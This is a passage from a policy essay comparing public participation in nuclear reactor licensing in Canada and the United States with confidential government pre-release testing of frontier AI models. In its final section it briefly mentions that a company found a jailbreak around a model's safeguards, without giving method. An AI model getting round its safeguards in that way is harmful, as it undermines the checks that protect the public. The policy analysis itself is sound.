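The six Indigenous recipients were awarded about 61% of the money. Four campaigning or public-interest groups shared $71,103, and one individual got the remaining $3,000. The Canadian Environmental Law Association's maximum later rose to $20,470 (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, *AMENDED C-PFP-23 DNNP-01-CELA*, 2024). The Chippewas of Georgina Island did not intervene, so ten of the 11 recipients were among the 85 intervenors, and the other 75 took part without a grant from this round.

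### The duty to consult Indigenous nations

Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before acting in ways that could harm their rights, including rights under treaties. Where appropriate, governments must also change their plans to accommodate those rights. The Commission acts for the Crown, the legal name for the state, and it can't grant a licence until it is satisfied that the Crown has met this duty.

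CNSC staff also consult Indigenous nations outside the hearing. At Darlington, the CNSC awarded up to $106,490.25 in additional funding for meetings with Alderville First Nation, Curve Lake First Nation and the Mississaugas of Scugog Island First Nation. The nations used the meetings to discuss the application and assess its effects on their rights. Including this money, Indigenous nations received about three-quarters of all the funding for the construction application.

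In February 2025, between the Darlington hearing and decision, the Federal Court ruled on the duty to consult in *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*. The case concerned the Commission's approval of a radioactive waste site at Chalk River, northwest of Ottawa. The court required the Commission to interpret the duty in light of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, including its standard of free, prior and informed consent. It sent the matter back for more consultation but did not give the First Nation a veto. In its Darlington decision, the Commission cited the ruling and accepted that the Declaration informs what the duty requires.

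The consultation led to specific obligations for OPG and the regulator's staff. The Michi Saagiig Nations, whose traditional lands include the site, asked for a way to hold OPG to its promises. The licence now requires the company to keep engaging with Indigenous nations throughout the licence term. The Commission also directed OPG to fund a study of Indigenous knowledge, hold monthly meetings about permits that could affect the nations' rights, and train everyone working on the project. The regulator's staff must involve the Michi Saagiig Nations in planning environmental sampling around the site. About a third of the written decision is about consultation.

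A First Nation can ask a court to overturn a licence because the Crown consulted it badly, so the Commission has a strong legal reason to take its participation seriously. An environmental group has no comparable right to consultation. A government that copied Canada's hearings and funding but not the duty to consult would probably get a weaker system.

### Small grants and short deadlines

The grants are small compared with the work. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets its hourly rate to recover its full costs, and that rate has been $335 since April 2026, according to its *Cost Recovery Program*. At that rate, all 11 Darlington awards together would buy about 570 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. The Canadian Environmental Law Association's original award would buy 53 hours. The CNSC plans to have 759 staff and spend about $144 million on nuclear regulation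 in 2026–27, according to its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026).

Outsiders don't need to repeat the whole review. A good engineer may be able to check one important assumption in fifty hours, and British inspectors also check only a sample. But fifty hours is not enough to find out which of several hundred assumptions most needs checking, and the new-information rule makes it risky for an intervenor to spend the grant looking.

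Intervenors also have little time. The guide for applicants says that the main documents are typically available 60 days before a proceeding and written interventions due 30 days before it, so an expert who starts on the first day has about a month. The Darlington hearing allowed more time because it had two parts. The rules required the company and the staff to file their main evidence by early September, nine weeks before the interventions were due.

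Some material still came late. The answers to the members' questions from Part 1 could not have been available before October, and the Commission issued two of its three rulings on confidential documents after the November deadline. The rules let the applicant and the staff supplement their evidence until a week before a hearing starts, but do not give intervenors the same right, although the Commission can relax them. An intervenor who has asked to speak can respond to new material in person, but one who filed only in writing has to rely on the members to notice any problems with it.

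### Reviews without a spoken hearing

The case for Canadian hearings is weaker when participants cannot speak with the Commission. Each year, staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) report on how safely the existing nuclear power plants are running. For the report on 2023, most of the public could comment only in writing, while Indigenous intervenors could also speak to the Commission. The funding was also smaller. Eight applicants asked for $153,464.05 and received up to $79,610.55, according to another CNSC *Participant Funding Program decision*.

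These reviews don't decide whether a plant gets a licence, so a shorter procedure is easier to justify. But the Commission also handles some licence changes in writing, as it did in 2021 when OPG wanted to produce a medical isotope at the existing Darlington station, according to the Canadian Environmental Law Association's *Casework*. A written procedure is cheaper and may be enough for a minor change, but intervenors can't watch a Commission member press the company for an answer, which is the main advantage of the Canadian system.

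### Decisions after the hearing

The Canadian Environmental Law Association also complains that the Commission left too much for later. Many intervenors had said the BWRX-300's design was not developed enough for a construction licence. The Commission granted the licence anyway, leaving some questions to its staff and deferring others to the operating licence. For instance, OPG must provide more analysis of severe accidents before it can pass the first of the construction licence's three hold points.

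The Commission delegated the release of each hold point to the executive vice-president in charge of regulatory operations, who can consent without another hearing. The staff must report on the project's progress at the Commission's public meetings and tell Indigenous nations when a hold point is released. But an outside engineer who spoke in January 2025 has no right to return and question the new analysis.

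Outsiders currently have the most say before some of the safety evidence exists. Holding a week of hearings every time a company finished another part of its design would be impractical, and construction would be slower if it had to wait for them. A better compromise might be to publish the new evidence and allow a few weeks for written comments before releasing a hold point.

### Whether the Commission ever says no

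Critics also doubt that the hearings can change the outcome. In June 2026 Senator Marilou McPhedran said that the Commission "has never denied a licence" and called it a proponent of the nuclear industry, according to the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission* (2026). Her remarks were a political charge, not an official count of refusals. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear reactor facility* describes the Commission as an independent tribunal at arm's length from government and "without ties to the nuclear industry".

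Even an exact refusal rate would be hard to interpret. Staff can tell a company that its application is inadequate long before a hearing, and a company that expects to lose may withdraw or never apply. A tribunal might therefore refuse very few licences whether it was careful or always agreed with its staff. The rate at which members depart from staff recommendations would be more informative. At Darlington they accepted the staff's proposed licence conditions and all three hold points, though they added instructions about reporting and about commitments to Indigenous nations. One case can't settle the question, but this one offers little evidence that the tribunal overrules its staff.

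The Commission is also not fully separate from the CNSC's staff. Pierre Tremblay, the Commission's president, sat at the Darlington hearing and also leads the CNSC, where the staff work. The members may well judge the staff's work independently, but this arrangement makes it harder to convince a sceptic that they do.

### The private design review

Canada can also review a design before anyone applies to build it. In a Vendor Design Review, a reactor company pays the CNSC's staff to check whether its design is likely to meet Canadian requirements and whether anything might prevent a licence. The review is optional, and its conclusions don't bind the Commission.

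This review is the nearest Canadian equivalent to GDA, but the public has no part in it. There is no hearing, and the company doesn't have to publish its submissions or answer comments. Participant funding isn't available either, because it has to be linked to a Commission proceeding and this review isn't one.

The CNSC published an executive summary of the BWRX-300 review in March 2023, after OPG had chosen the reactor and applied to build it. The Commission's January 2024 hearing on the old environmental assessment dealt with a narrower question than whether the design was safe. Outsiders first got a formal hearing on the full construction application in October 2024, almost three years after OPG had chosen the design.

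Canadians therefore get a better hearing than people who comment during GDA, but only after the company has committed itself to a design. The CNSC could fix this timing problem without giving up the hearings by publishing the staff's full findings on a design and inviting comments before a buyer chooses it.

### Changes proposed in 2026

The hearing rules were last amended in 2007, according to the Government of Canada's official text, current to September 30, 2026. The funding also continues, and some offers have grown. In November 2026 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission offered up to $300,000 for participants in the licence renewal of Chalk River Laboratories, twice the original offer for Darlington, according to its *Participant Funding Program*.

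The government has proposed changing the CNSC's responsibilities so that it conducts impact assessments of nuclear projects' environmental, social and economic effects, and coordinates federal permits and consultation with Indigenous peoples, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Nuclear Regulatory Framework Review Process*. Bill C-39 would have the CNSC lead these assessments, according to The Civics Project's *C-39*. Meyer (2026), in *Carney’s Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*, reports that the bill had passed the House of Commons by December 3 and was waiting for the Senate.

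Having one body do all this could spare people from making the same argument twice. But in *CELA reacts to federal proposal to gut environmental reviews* (2026), Theresa McClenaghan, director of the Canadian Environmental Law Association, said the proposal "puts the fox in charge of the hen house". McPhedran made her charge about refusals while opposing the same transfer. If the CNSC took over, people who distrust it would lose a separate federal assessor, and their confidence in the process would depend more on the CNSC's hearings.

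The government also wants to finish federal reviews of nuclear projects within two years, according to Mondaq. The Darlington construction application took 29 months, even though OPG already had an environmental assessment and a licence to prepare the site. Funded intervenors need time to apply for money, hire someone and read the evidence, so a two-year limit would work for them only if the CNSC offered funding and released documents much earlier than it did at Darlington.

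## The case for trial-type hearings, as in the United States

At a Canadian hearing, an engineer who gets a weak answer from the company has to hope that a member of the tribunal will press for a better one. In an American contested hearing, if a party has an admitted contention that the company underestimated a flood, the company must respond with evidence. A panel of judges must then decide the point and give reasons, unless the dispute is settled or dismissed first.

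Defenders of the American system prefer it to comments and short presentations because it requires an answer to a specific dispute. A board that admits a single contention about flooding has to decide whether the company's estimate is sound, while a regulator that receives forty comments about flooding can consider them all and conclude, in general terms, that the site is safe.

The applicant also carries the burden of proof. The objector needs enough evidence to raise the issue, but if the judges can't tell at the end who is right, the applicant loses on that issue. In the British comments process, the company's answer stands unless an inspector decides to pursue the matter.

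The judges are also separate from the regulator's staff who reviewed the application. Those staff can appear before the judges as a party and have to defend their analysis, much as the company does. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) cites the boards' independence and their legal and technical expertise as reasons for having them run contested hearings. The judges' independence is limited, because they work for the NRC and the commissioners who head the agency can reverse their decisions.

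### Getting into the case

Under section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, when the NRC proposes to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence, it must hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected" requests one, and it must admit that person as a party. An objector can therefore contest a change to an existing plant, such as an increase in its power output, as well as the construction of a new one.

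The NRC announces the opportunity to request a hearing in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. For a complex application, people then have 60 days to file a petition. In cases about building or running a power reactor, the NRC presumes that anyone who lives within 50 miles has standing. A group can rely on a member who lives that close and has authorised it to act for them. The state, local government or federally recognised tribe where the plant would be located doesn't have to show standing. The standing requirement therefore excludes few people who live near a proposed reactor, and it is harder for them to submit an admissible contention.

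Suppose a company wants to build a reactor beside a river, 40 miles downstream of a large dam. In its application, the company estimates the highest flood that rainfall could cause and plans to put the emergency generators two feet above that level. A local group asks a hydrologist to read the application, and the hydrologist notices that the company has not considered a dam failure. The hydrologist calculates that a failure would raise the water another six feet and flood the generators, which are supposed to power the cooling pumps when the plant loses outside electricity.

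The group's contention has to meet six requirements:

| Requirement | What the group could file | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue | The flood estimate omits dam failure, so the generators could flood | "The site is unsafe" |
| Explain the basis briefly | The dam holds enough water to exceed the estimated flood | No reason for doubting the estimate |
| Stay within the scope of the proceeding | The company is asking to build at this site, below this dam | An argument that the country should build wind farms instead |
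| Raise something material to a finding the NRC must make | Safety equipment must be able to withstand floods | An error too small for the water to reach the generators |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | The hydrologist's calculation and the dam's records | An expert's bare statement that the estimate is wrong |
| Show a genuine dispute with the application | The pages that contain the estimate, and an explanation of what is missing | A petition that overlooks a later chapter on dam failure |

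A contention that fails any of the six requirements is inadmissible. The company and the NRC's staff can file answers arguing that the contention fails, and the group can reply. At this stage the board decides only whether there is a real dispute to hear, not whether the hydrologist is right.

The group also can't use a contention to challenge the NRC's regulations. If the hydrologist thinks the flood rules themselves are too weak, the group must either ask the NRC to change them or show that special circumstances justify an exception in this case.

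Even an admitted contention may never reach a hearing. The company could add the missing dam-failure analysis to its application, and the board would then dismiss the contention as moot because it challenged only the omission. The group would have made the company do the analysis, but it would not have won a ruling. To dispute the new analysis, it would have to file a new contention.

### From disclosure to appeal

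Once the board admits the contention, each side must name its experts and hand over relevant documents without waiting for a request. The NRC's staff have disclosure duties too. At the time of the NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012), the existing rule required them to disclose all documents supporting their review. A board can use a protective order to let a party's representatives read some confidential material. If the local group's members had been commenters in Britain or participants in Canada, they could have sought the company's working papers only by persuading the regulator to ask for them.

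The experts then file written testimony and respond to each other's. The NRC made its hearings much less formal in 2004. Under the procedures it adopted for most cases, the judges question the witnesses. The parties can suggest questions, but they can cross-examine a witness only if the board finds this necessary for a sound decision. This makes "trial-type" a slightly misleading name, and on this point the American hearing is closer to the Canadian one than people often assume.

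An American licensing board normally has three members, two of them with technical or similar expertise, and can spend days on one calculation. The Canadian tribunal at Darlington had five days for all 85 intervenors and every subject they raised. The American board also has the disclosed documents and each expert's written position in front of it, which makes it harder for a witness to give a vague answer.

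The board issues an initial decision on the contention. If the group wins, the company has to correct the flood analysis or protect the generators before it can get its licence. If the company wins, the decision normally takes effect at once, even if the group appeals, so the NRC can issue the licence once it finishes the rest of its review.

The losing side can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that only parties to a licensing proceeding can challenge the licence in court. Texas had commented on the environmental study for a nuclear waste store in the west of the state, and a local landowner, Fasken, had tried to intervene and failed. Neither counted as a party, so neither could challenge the licence. Someone who is refused admission as a party can still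 appeal against the refusal.

### The mandatory hearing

Even if nobody filed an admissible contention about the reactor in the example, the NRC would have to hold the mandatory hearing before permitting construction. Until this year, the commissioners used that hearing to question the staff and the company about the finished review. Members of the public could watch but not take part as parties.

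Some of the rules for these hearings stem from *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor could not leave environmental issues out of hearings that covered safety. The agency responded in 1972 by listing environmental questions that the presiding officer had to decide, including whether a project's benefits outweighed its costs.

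The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), published in April and effective from May 15, removed those questions. The agency argued that the court had required it only to treat environmental and safety issues equally. It had already dropped other lists of required findings in 2007. The agency classed the 2026 change as a rule of procedure, so it took no public comments.

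When the NRC moved the hearing to the start of the review in June, it also changed the hearing's purpose. The NRC (2026) now treats it as a way to engage the public and exchange information, including for applications already under review. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said holding hearings earlier would give the public "greater visibility into licensing decisions".

The Pennsylvania watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert objects to almost every part of the change. Its *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* points out that the hearing now takes place 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review, before the staff have written their safety and environmental analysis. A staff facilitator can run it without a commissioner present, and it produces no findings.

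The NRC is probably right that people can influence a review more easily at the start than at the end. But in the old hearing, the commissioners checked the staff's work in public before granting a licence, and an early meeting can't do that. The NRC could have added an early meeting and kept the old hearing. It said it moved the hearing partly to keep it from delaying a licence that was otherwise ready.

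### Reactor designs approved by rulemaking

The United States doesn't approve every reactor design through a trial-type hearing. Since 1989 a vendor has been able to have a standard design certified separately from any application to build it (NRC, 2016). The same rules, known as Part 52, introduced early site permits and a combined licence to build and operate a plant. Before then, a company had to get a construction permit and later apply for an operating licence, and it can still choose that route.

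Certification is the closest American equivalent to GDA, but the result is a regulation. The NRC's staff review the design, and the agency publishes a proposed rule that anyone can comment on without standing or a contention. The agency must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, and a court can review whether it did so properly. The NRC certified NuScale's small reactor this way in January 2023. American commenters therefore get their answer from the regulator, while in GDA most get it from the company.

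The disadvantage for a local group comes later, when a company proposes to build the certified design nearby. The design is by then part of the regulations, so ordinarily nobody can challenge it in a contention. If the company in the flood example had chosen a certified reactor, the group could still have disputed the flood level at the site, but not whether the certified cooling system was good enough.

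Some companies apply without a certified design. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, did so in May 2025 when it sought a construction permit for a BWRX-300 in Tennessee. Such an application leaves the design open to contentions, so the company's choice of route partly determines how much of a reactor an American can contest.

### No public money for intervenors

The NRC can't help pay the hydrologist in the example. Section 502 of the *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, which Congress passed in 1992, prohibits using money from that Act, or from later energy and water spending acts, to pay the expenses of parties who intervene in the proceedings those acts fund. The NRC gets its budget through these acts. Annual spending laws had contained similar bans since the early 1980s.

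In 1974 the Senate supported including payments to intervenors in the bill that created the NRC, but the final law left them out. In 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, advised that the NRC could already pay people who couldn't afford to take part, if it found that it could not make a proper decision without them. Later that year the NRC declined to set up a general programme and left the matter to Congress.

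Supporters of funding argued that a hearing could not test an application properly when only one side could afford experts. Opponents replied that the NRC's staff already represented the public interest, and that taxpayers should not pay for delay. The argument about delay is stronger in the United States than in Canada, because a funded party can do more to lengthen an American case.

The lack of funding also matters more in America. A Canadian intervenor can speak for ten minutes about a concern and leave the tribunal to investigate, but an American one usually needs an expert before the case begins. The petition must contain facts or expert opinion, and the right to see the company's working papers starts only after the board admits a contention. The NRC estimates that an applicant spends 3,925 hours on each such proceeding, according to the investor newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on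 Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026).

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity prices, awards compensation to intervenors after a case ends. A group that represents customers and would otherwise face significant financial hardship gives notice early in the case that it intends to claim. It can recover reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts if it made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of its factual, legal or policy argument. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

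A group concerned about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California could therefore be paid for showing the state commission that the plant costs too much, but not for showing the NRC that it is unsafe, even if the same engineer did both pieces of work.

California's approach rewards useful work and gives nobody a reason to prolong a hopeless argument. But a group must pay its costs up front and may never recover them, which suits established organisations better than new ones. The approach would also need adjusting for reactor hearings. The local group in the flood example might make the company analyse dam failure and then have its contention dismissed as moot. If payment depended only on the final decision, the group would receive nothing.

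### The new timetable

The contested-hearing rule that the NRC finalised in October took effect on December 3, 2026, and applies to proceedings announced on or after that date. It is the largest change to these hearings since 2004.

Congress and the president both set deadlines for the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires it to finish any hearings within two years of accepting certain applications, mainly for approved designs on existing reactor sites. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, set shorter deadlines and applied them more widely. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an old one within a year. Its previous timetable for contested hearings would have missed these deadlines in most cases.

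The NRC first repealed several procedural rules on November 26, 2025, saying they duplicated or conflicted with existing law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The March 2026 proposal went much further. According to Gayed, the final version dropped some of the new demands on objectors and added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines.

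| | Earlier practice | March 2026 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidentiary hearing starts | Generally after the staff finish their review | As soon as practicable after a contention is admitted | Immediately after admission, with exceptions |
| Length of the evidentiary stage | About nine months on paper, and substantially longer on average | A few months | About 3.5 to 4.5 months |
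| Standing and contentions | Decided together | Decided in separate rounds | Decided together |
| Evidence in the first filing | Enough to show a genuine dispute | More of the party's full case | Enough to show a genuine dispute |
| Length of most whole proceedings | No binding limit | 8 to 14 months | 11 to 13.5 months |

The NRC now has three hearing tracks. The Standard track is for the most complex cases, such as a new reactor without an approved design. The Focused track includes most licence renewals, and the Expedited track includes small increases in a plant's power. In a Standard case, the NRC aims to finish the hearing 262 days after the notice. Objectors have the first 60 days to file. Answers, a reply and a ruling on admission follow, and the board has the last 135 days to hear the evidence and decide. A board can extend its deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". The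 longer figure of 11 to 13.5 months presumably allows for later contentions and appeals.

Under the rule, the staff also no longer have to compile a separate hearing file, parties generally don't have to disclose internal text messages, and a board doesn't have to hold an oral hearing by default. The judges might therefore decide the flood contention from the two experts' written evidence. This would be quicker, but it would weaken one of the better arguments for the American approach, because judges reading two conflicting calculations can't ask follow-up questions on the spot. Boards can still question witnesses orally when they think it necessary.

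Starting the hearing early could help the group, because a company may find it easier to move its generators while the staff are still reviewing the design. But outsiders often learn which parts of an application are weak from the staff's safety evaluation, and the hearing may now finish before that evaluation appears. In March the NRC responded by leaving enough time for a second round of contentions based on new and materially different information. It also made an exception to the immediate start for cases in which the staff can't yet take a position.

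The March proposal would also close the record on a set date, generally the day on which the board should decide the first round. After that, an objector would have to meet the much stricter test for reopening a case, which the NRC reserves for critical issues. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good reason for its lateness, so filing one would not be enough to hold up a licence.

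The NRC also proposed to end "discretionary intervention", under which a board can admit someone without standing whose knowledge would help it. Gayed doesn't include this among the proposals that the NRC later abandoned, so the NRC has probably ended it. It was the only way an American board could admit the distant physicist, whom the Canadian tribunal would admit on expertise alone.

### Complaints from both sides

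The nuclear industry has long complained that contested hearings take too long and achieve too little. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes them as "formalistic, lengthy and costly" despite several earlier reforms. Orrick thinks some of the litigation has had little to do with public health, safety or the environment. The NRC largely accepts the point about time. It expects its new rule to streamline hearings to save $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, about half of it for applicants.

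The complaint about relevance is harder to assess. A contention must already be material to a finding the NRC has to make, so a board should never admit one that is legally irrelevant. But many contentions concern the environmental study that federal law requires, and a company can spend months defending a paragraph of that study without anything changing at the plant. Shorter hearings reduce the cost of such disputes but do not steer objectors towards the issues that matter most for safety.

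Public-interest groups, by contrast, complain that the admission test excludes valid concerns. The NRC tightened the test in 1989, and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the change in court and lost in 1990. The commissioners have since called the rule "strict by design". They say that boards had been spending months on contentions based on little more than speculation, and that hearings should be for people who can point to a real dispute.

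The NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. It expects boards to grant requests in about 60% of these proceedings, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. These forecasts suggest that the test is demanding but far from impossible to meet. They can't show how many rejected petitions made a sound point but presented it badly or filed it too late.

The agency also replies that its staff must review the whole application whether or not anyone objects, so they still examine a subject when a contention about it is rejected. That is a fair answer if the staff have already noticed the problem, but much less satisfactory if they have missed the dam too and the group was turned away because it couldn't afford a hydrologist within 60 days.

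## The case for confidential government testing of AI models

In the United States and Britain, the developer of an AI model tests it, and government specialists may test it too. Outsiders have no formal part in the decision to release the model, so they cannot file a petition against its release, even if they can afford an expert. The main argument for this arrangement is that the best evidence that a model is dangerous often shows people how to misuse it.

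### Checks before release in late 2026

Developers do most of the testing. They test, for example, whether a model can exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when testers try to get around them. They usually publish the results in a *system card*, a report that a developer writes about its own model. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developer or by a vendor it chose.

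The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release if developers submit them. Its budget is $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too small for systematic testing. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation.

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary route, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The National Security Agency leads the design of a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", who get them ahead of the public. The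 order rules out any licensing requirement, but the law firm expects pressure on companies to join because voluntary schemes that most of an industry follows tend to become the expected standard.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December, the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan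 (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Developers have some legal duties, mostly concerning what they must assess and disclose. The main provisions of California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), they include disclosure rules, penalties and whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar core requirements. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers, and several American companies have signed its accompanying code of practice. None of these laws requires developers to get a government's approval before releasing a model.

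### Reasons to leave the public out

Suppose government testers discover that a model can combine two minor flaws in a widely used email server to take control of it. A full public record would describe the flaws and how to exploit them, and attackers could use them before the server's owners had installed a fix. Publishing the test would also make it less useful, because developers could train their next models to do well on it. Reactor safety cases contain sensitive material too, but someone who finds a mistake in a flood calculation can't do much harm with it.

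Some of the best tests may also depend on classified information. An intelligence agency might know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, and could check whether a model would help them. Khan agrees that the government has valuable information and expertise, but points out that its agencies still lack the clearances and channels needed to share them for model testing.

Developers also release frontier models every few months. American objectors get 60 days just to file a petition against a complex reactor application, twice the longest period for which the government gets a model under the executive order. By the time judges ruled on an AI model, its developer might have replaced it. Delay can harm safety too, for instance if defenders need the new model to find flaws in their own systems.

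Few outsiders have the skills to check this work. Khan writes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today" and that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. A retired engineer at home can check a published calculation about a spent fuel pond. An outsider checking a claim that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon would need to know a lot about biological weapons and have access to the model, possibly with its safeguards removed. Giving many people that access would create some of the risk that the testing is meant to reduce.

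Companies could also use hearings to delay their competitors. A company about to launch its own model could pay for an objection to a rival's, and even a weak objection would be worth the money if it took three weeks to dismiss. People who want to stop AI development would have a reason to contest every release. An admission test like the American one for contentions would keep out some of these objections, but applying it would also take time.

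The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the details of tests secret, but a much weaker reason to hide which kinds of harm the government tests for or who makes the decision. The need for speed is an argument against holding a hearing on every model, but not against consulting people about the testing rules, which can stay in force for many models. Closed testing partly causes the shortage of skilled outsiders, since few people will learn to review evidence they never see.

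### Proposals for compulsory testing

OpenAI published a plan for compulsory testing in June 2026, which Khan annotated for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It would assess what each model could do and how well the safeguards worked. It could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

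Khan objects that this check would not block a model's release once the deadline passed. Developers would still be liable for severe harm, but damages paid after a biological attack would not undo it. Because of the deadline, the check would also be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release.

The public would get more information. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. They would also publish reports on how they assess and manage severe risks, though they could redact these to protect security and trade secrets, and Khan thinks those exceptions could cover almost anything. But outsiders would have no right to comment on a model before its release or to have anyone answer their objections.

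The plan also gives little detail about who would control the testing standards. CAISI would write them with developers and rely partly on the developers' own measurements. Khan worries that the companies would then decide what counts as dangerous. American agencies normally have to consult the public before they change binding rules, but OpenAI left that process out. The company also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI was ready, the state rules would disappear with no working replacement.

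Anthropic published a different plan eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Sexton also wants a failed review to stop a release. The Third Way memo, published in August 2026, sets out two ways to organise the reviews. CAISI could do them itself, which would be simple and make it easier to use classified information. But government agencies can be slow, and a president could use the power for reasons other than safety. Or the government could license private auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. They might work faster and be less exposed to political pressure, but the AI companies would be paying them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Sexton thinks CAISI would need at least $100 million a year under either option.

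The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, provides for such auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

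Sexton wants evaluations to be "as transparent as practicable so the public can understand the decision-making process". This would give people an explanation they often don't get now. But Sexton does not propose a comment period, a hearing or an appeal, so outsiders would have no way to dispute it.

### Approving AI models like medicines

Sexton's proposal is a form of what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in their work on drug approval, call *approval regulation*. The government requires a minimum amount of experimental testing and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. A drug company, for example, has to run clinical trials and can't sell the drug until the regulator has judged the results. The basic structure could work for AI, since a developer can run required tests and a government can withhold permission until it has seen the results.

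Carpenter finds that the comparison with drugs fits less well when defining the product. A pill has a fixed composition, but a developer can change a model's safeguards, connect it to new tools or update it a week after release, and someone has to decide which of these changes need a new licence. A clinical trial can also estimate how many patients will suffer a side effect, but nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the worst harms a model might cause.

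Carpenter's other two difficulties are that the risks may spread from one person or system to others, and that responsibility is divided. One company might train a model, another might build a medical product with it, and a hospital might decide how doctors use it. Carpenter thinks better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

There are two more reasons to include outsiders. If a model can harm people who never use it, they have a stake in its approval that people who don't take a particular drug usually lack. The hospital also shares responsibility, and it knows things about its own staff and procedures that neither the developer nor CAISI can learn by testing the model.

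Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American courts would uphold approval regulation. They consider requiring permission to train a model, to offer online access to it, or to release its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could then copy. They draw on the regulation of aircraft, medicines and reactors, and take from reactors the idea of building in accident prevention, for example by keeping a model on computers with no outside connection.

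They conclude that approval regulation would probably be lawful if Congress authorised it, partly because developers with a grievance would have procedural safeguards. They worry most that agencies' rulemaking procedures would be too slow for AI. An agency could save time by consulting the public less, but people might then lose the chance to comment that they get on ordinary regulations.

### Who checks the testers

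If government testers make a mistake in private, nobody outside can notice it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. No outside experts check either decision. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are classified.

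The White House has also kept the wider testing framework secret. When it finalised the framework in August 2026, an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, said that secrecy encourages corruption and leads to "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

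An export control directive effectively cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide on June 12, 2026. The case shows how little outsiders can learn even about a major decision. Sexton says the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was riskier than other models. Another company had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who were not involved in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently.

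The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. It may have had good reasons for imposing and lifting them, but outsiders can't tell whether the decisions were careful or political. The case also weakens the argument that public hearings would let companies obstruct each other, because a private report from one company led the government to take another's model off the market.

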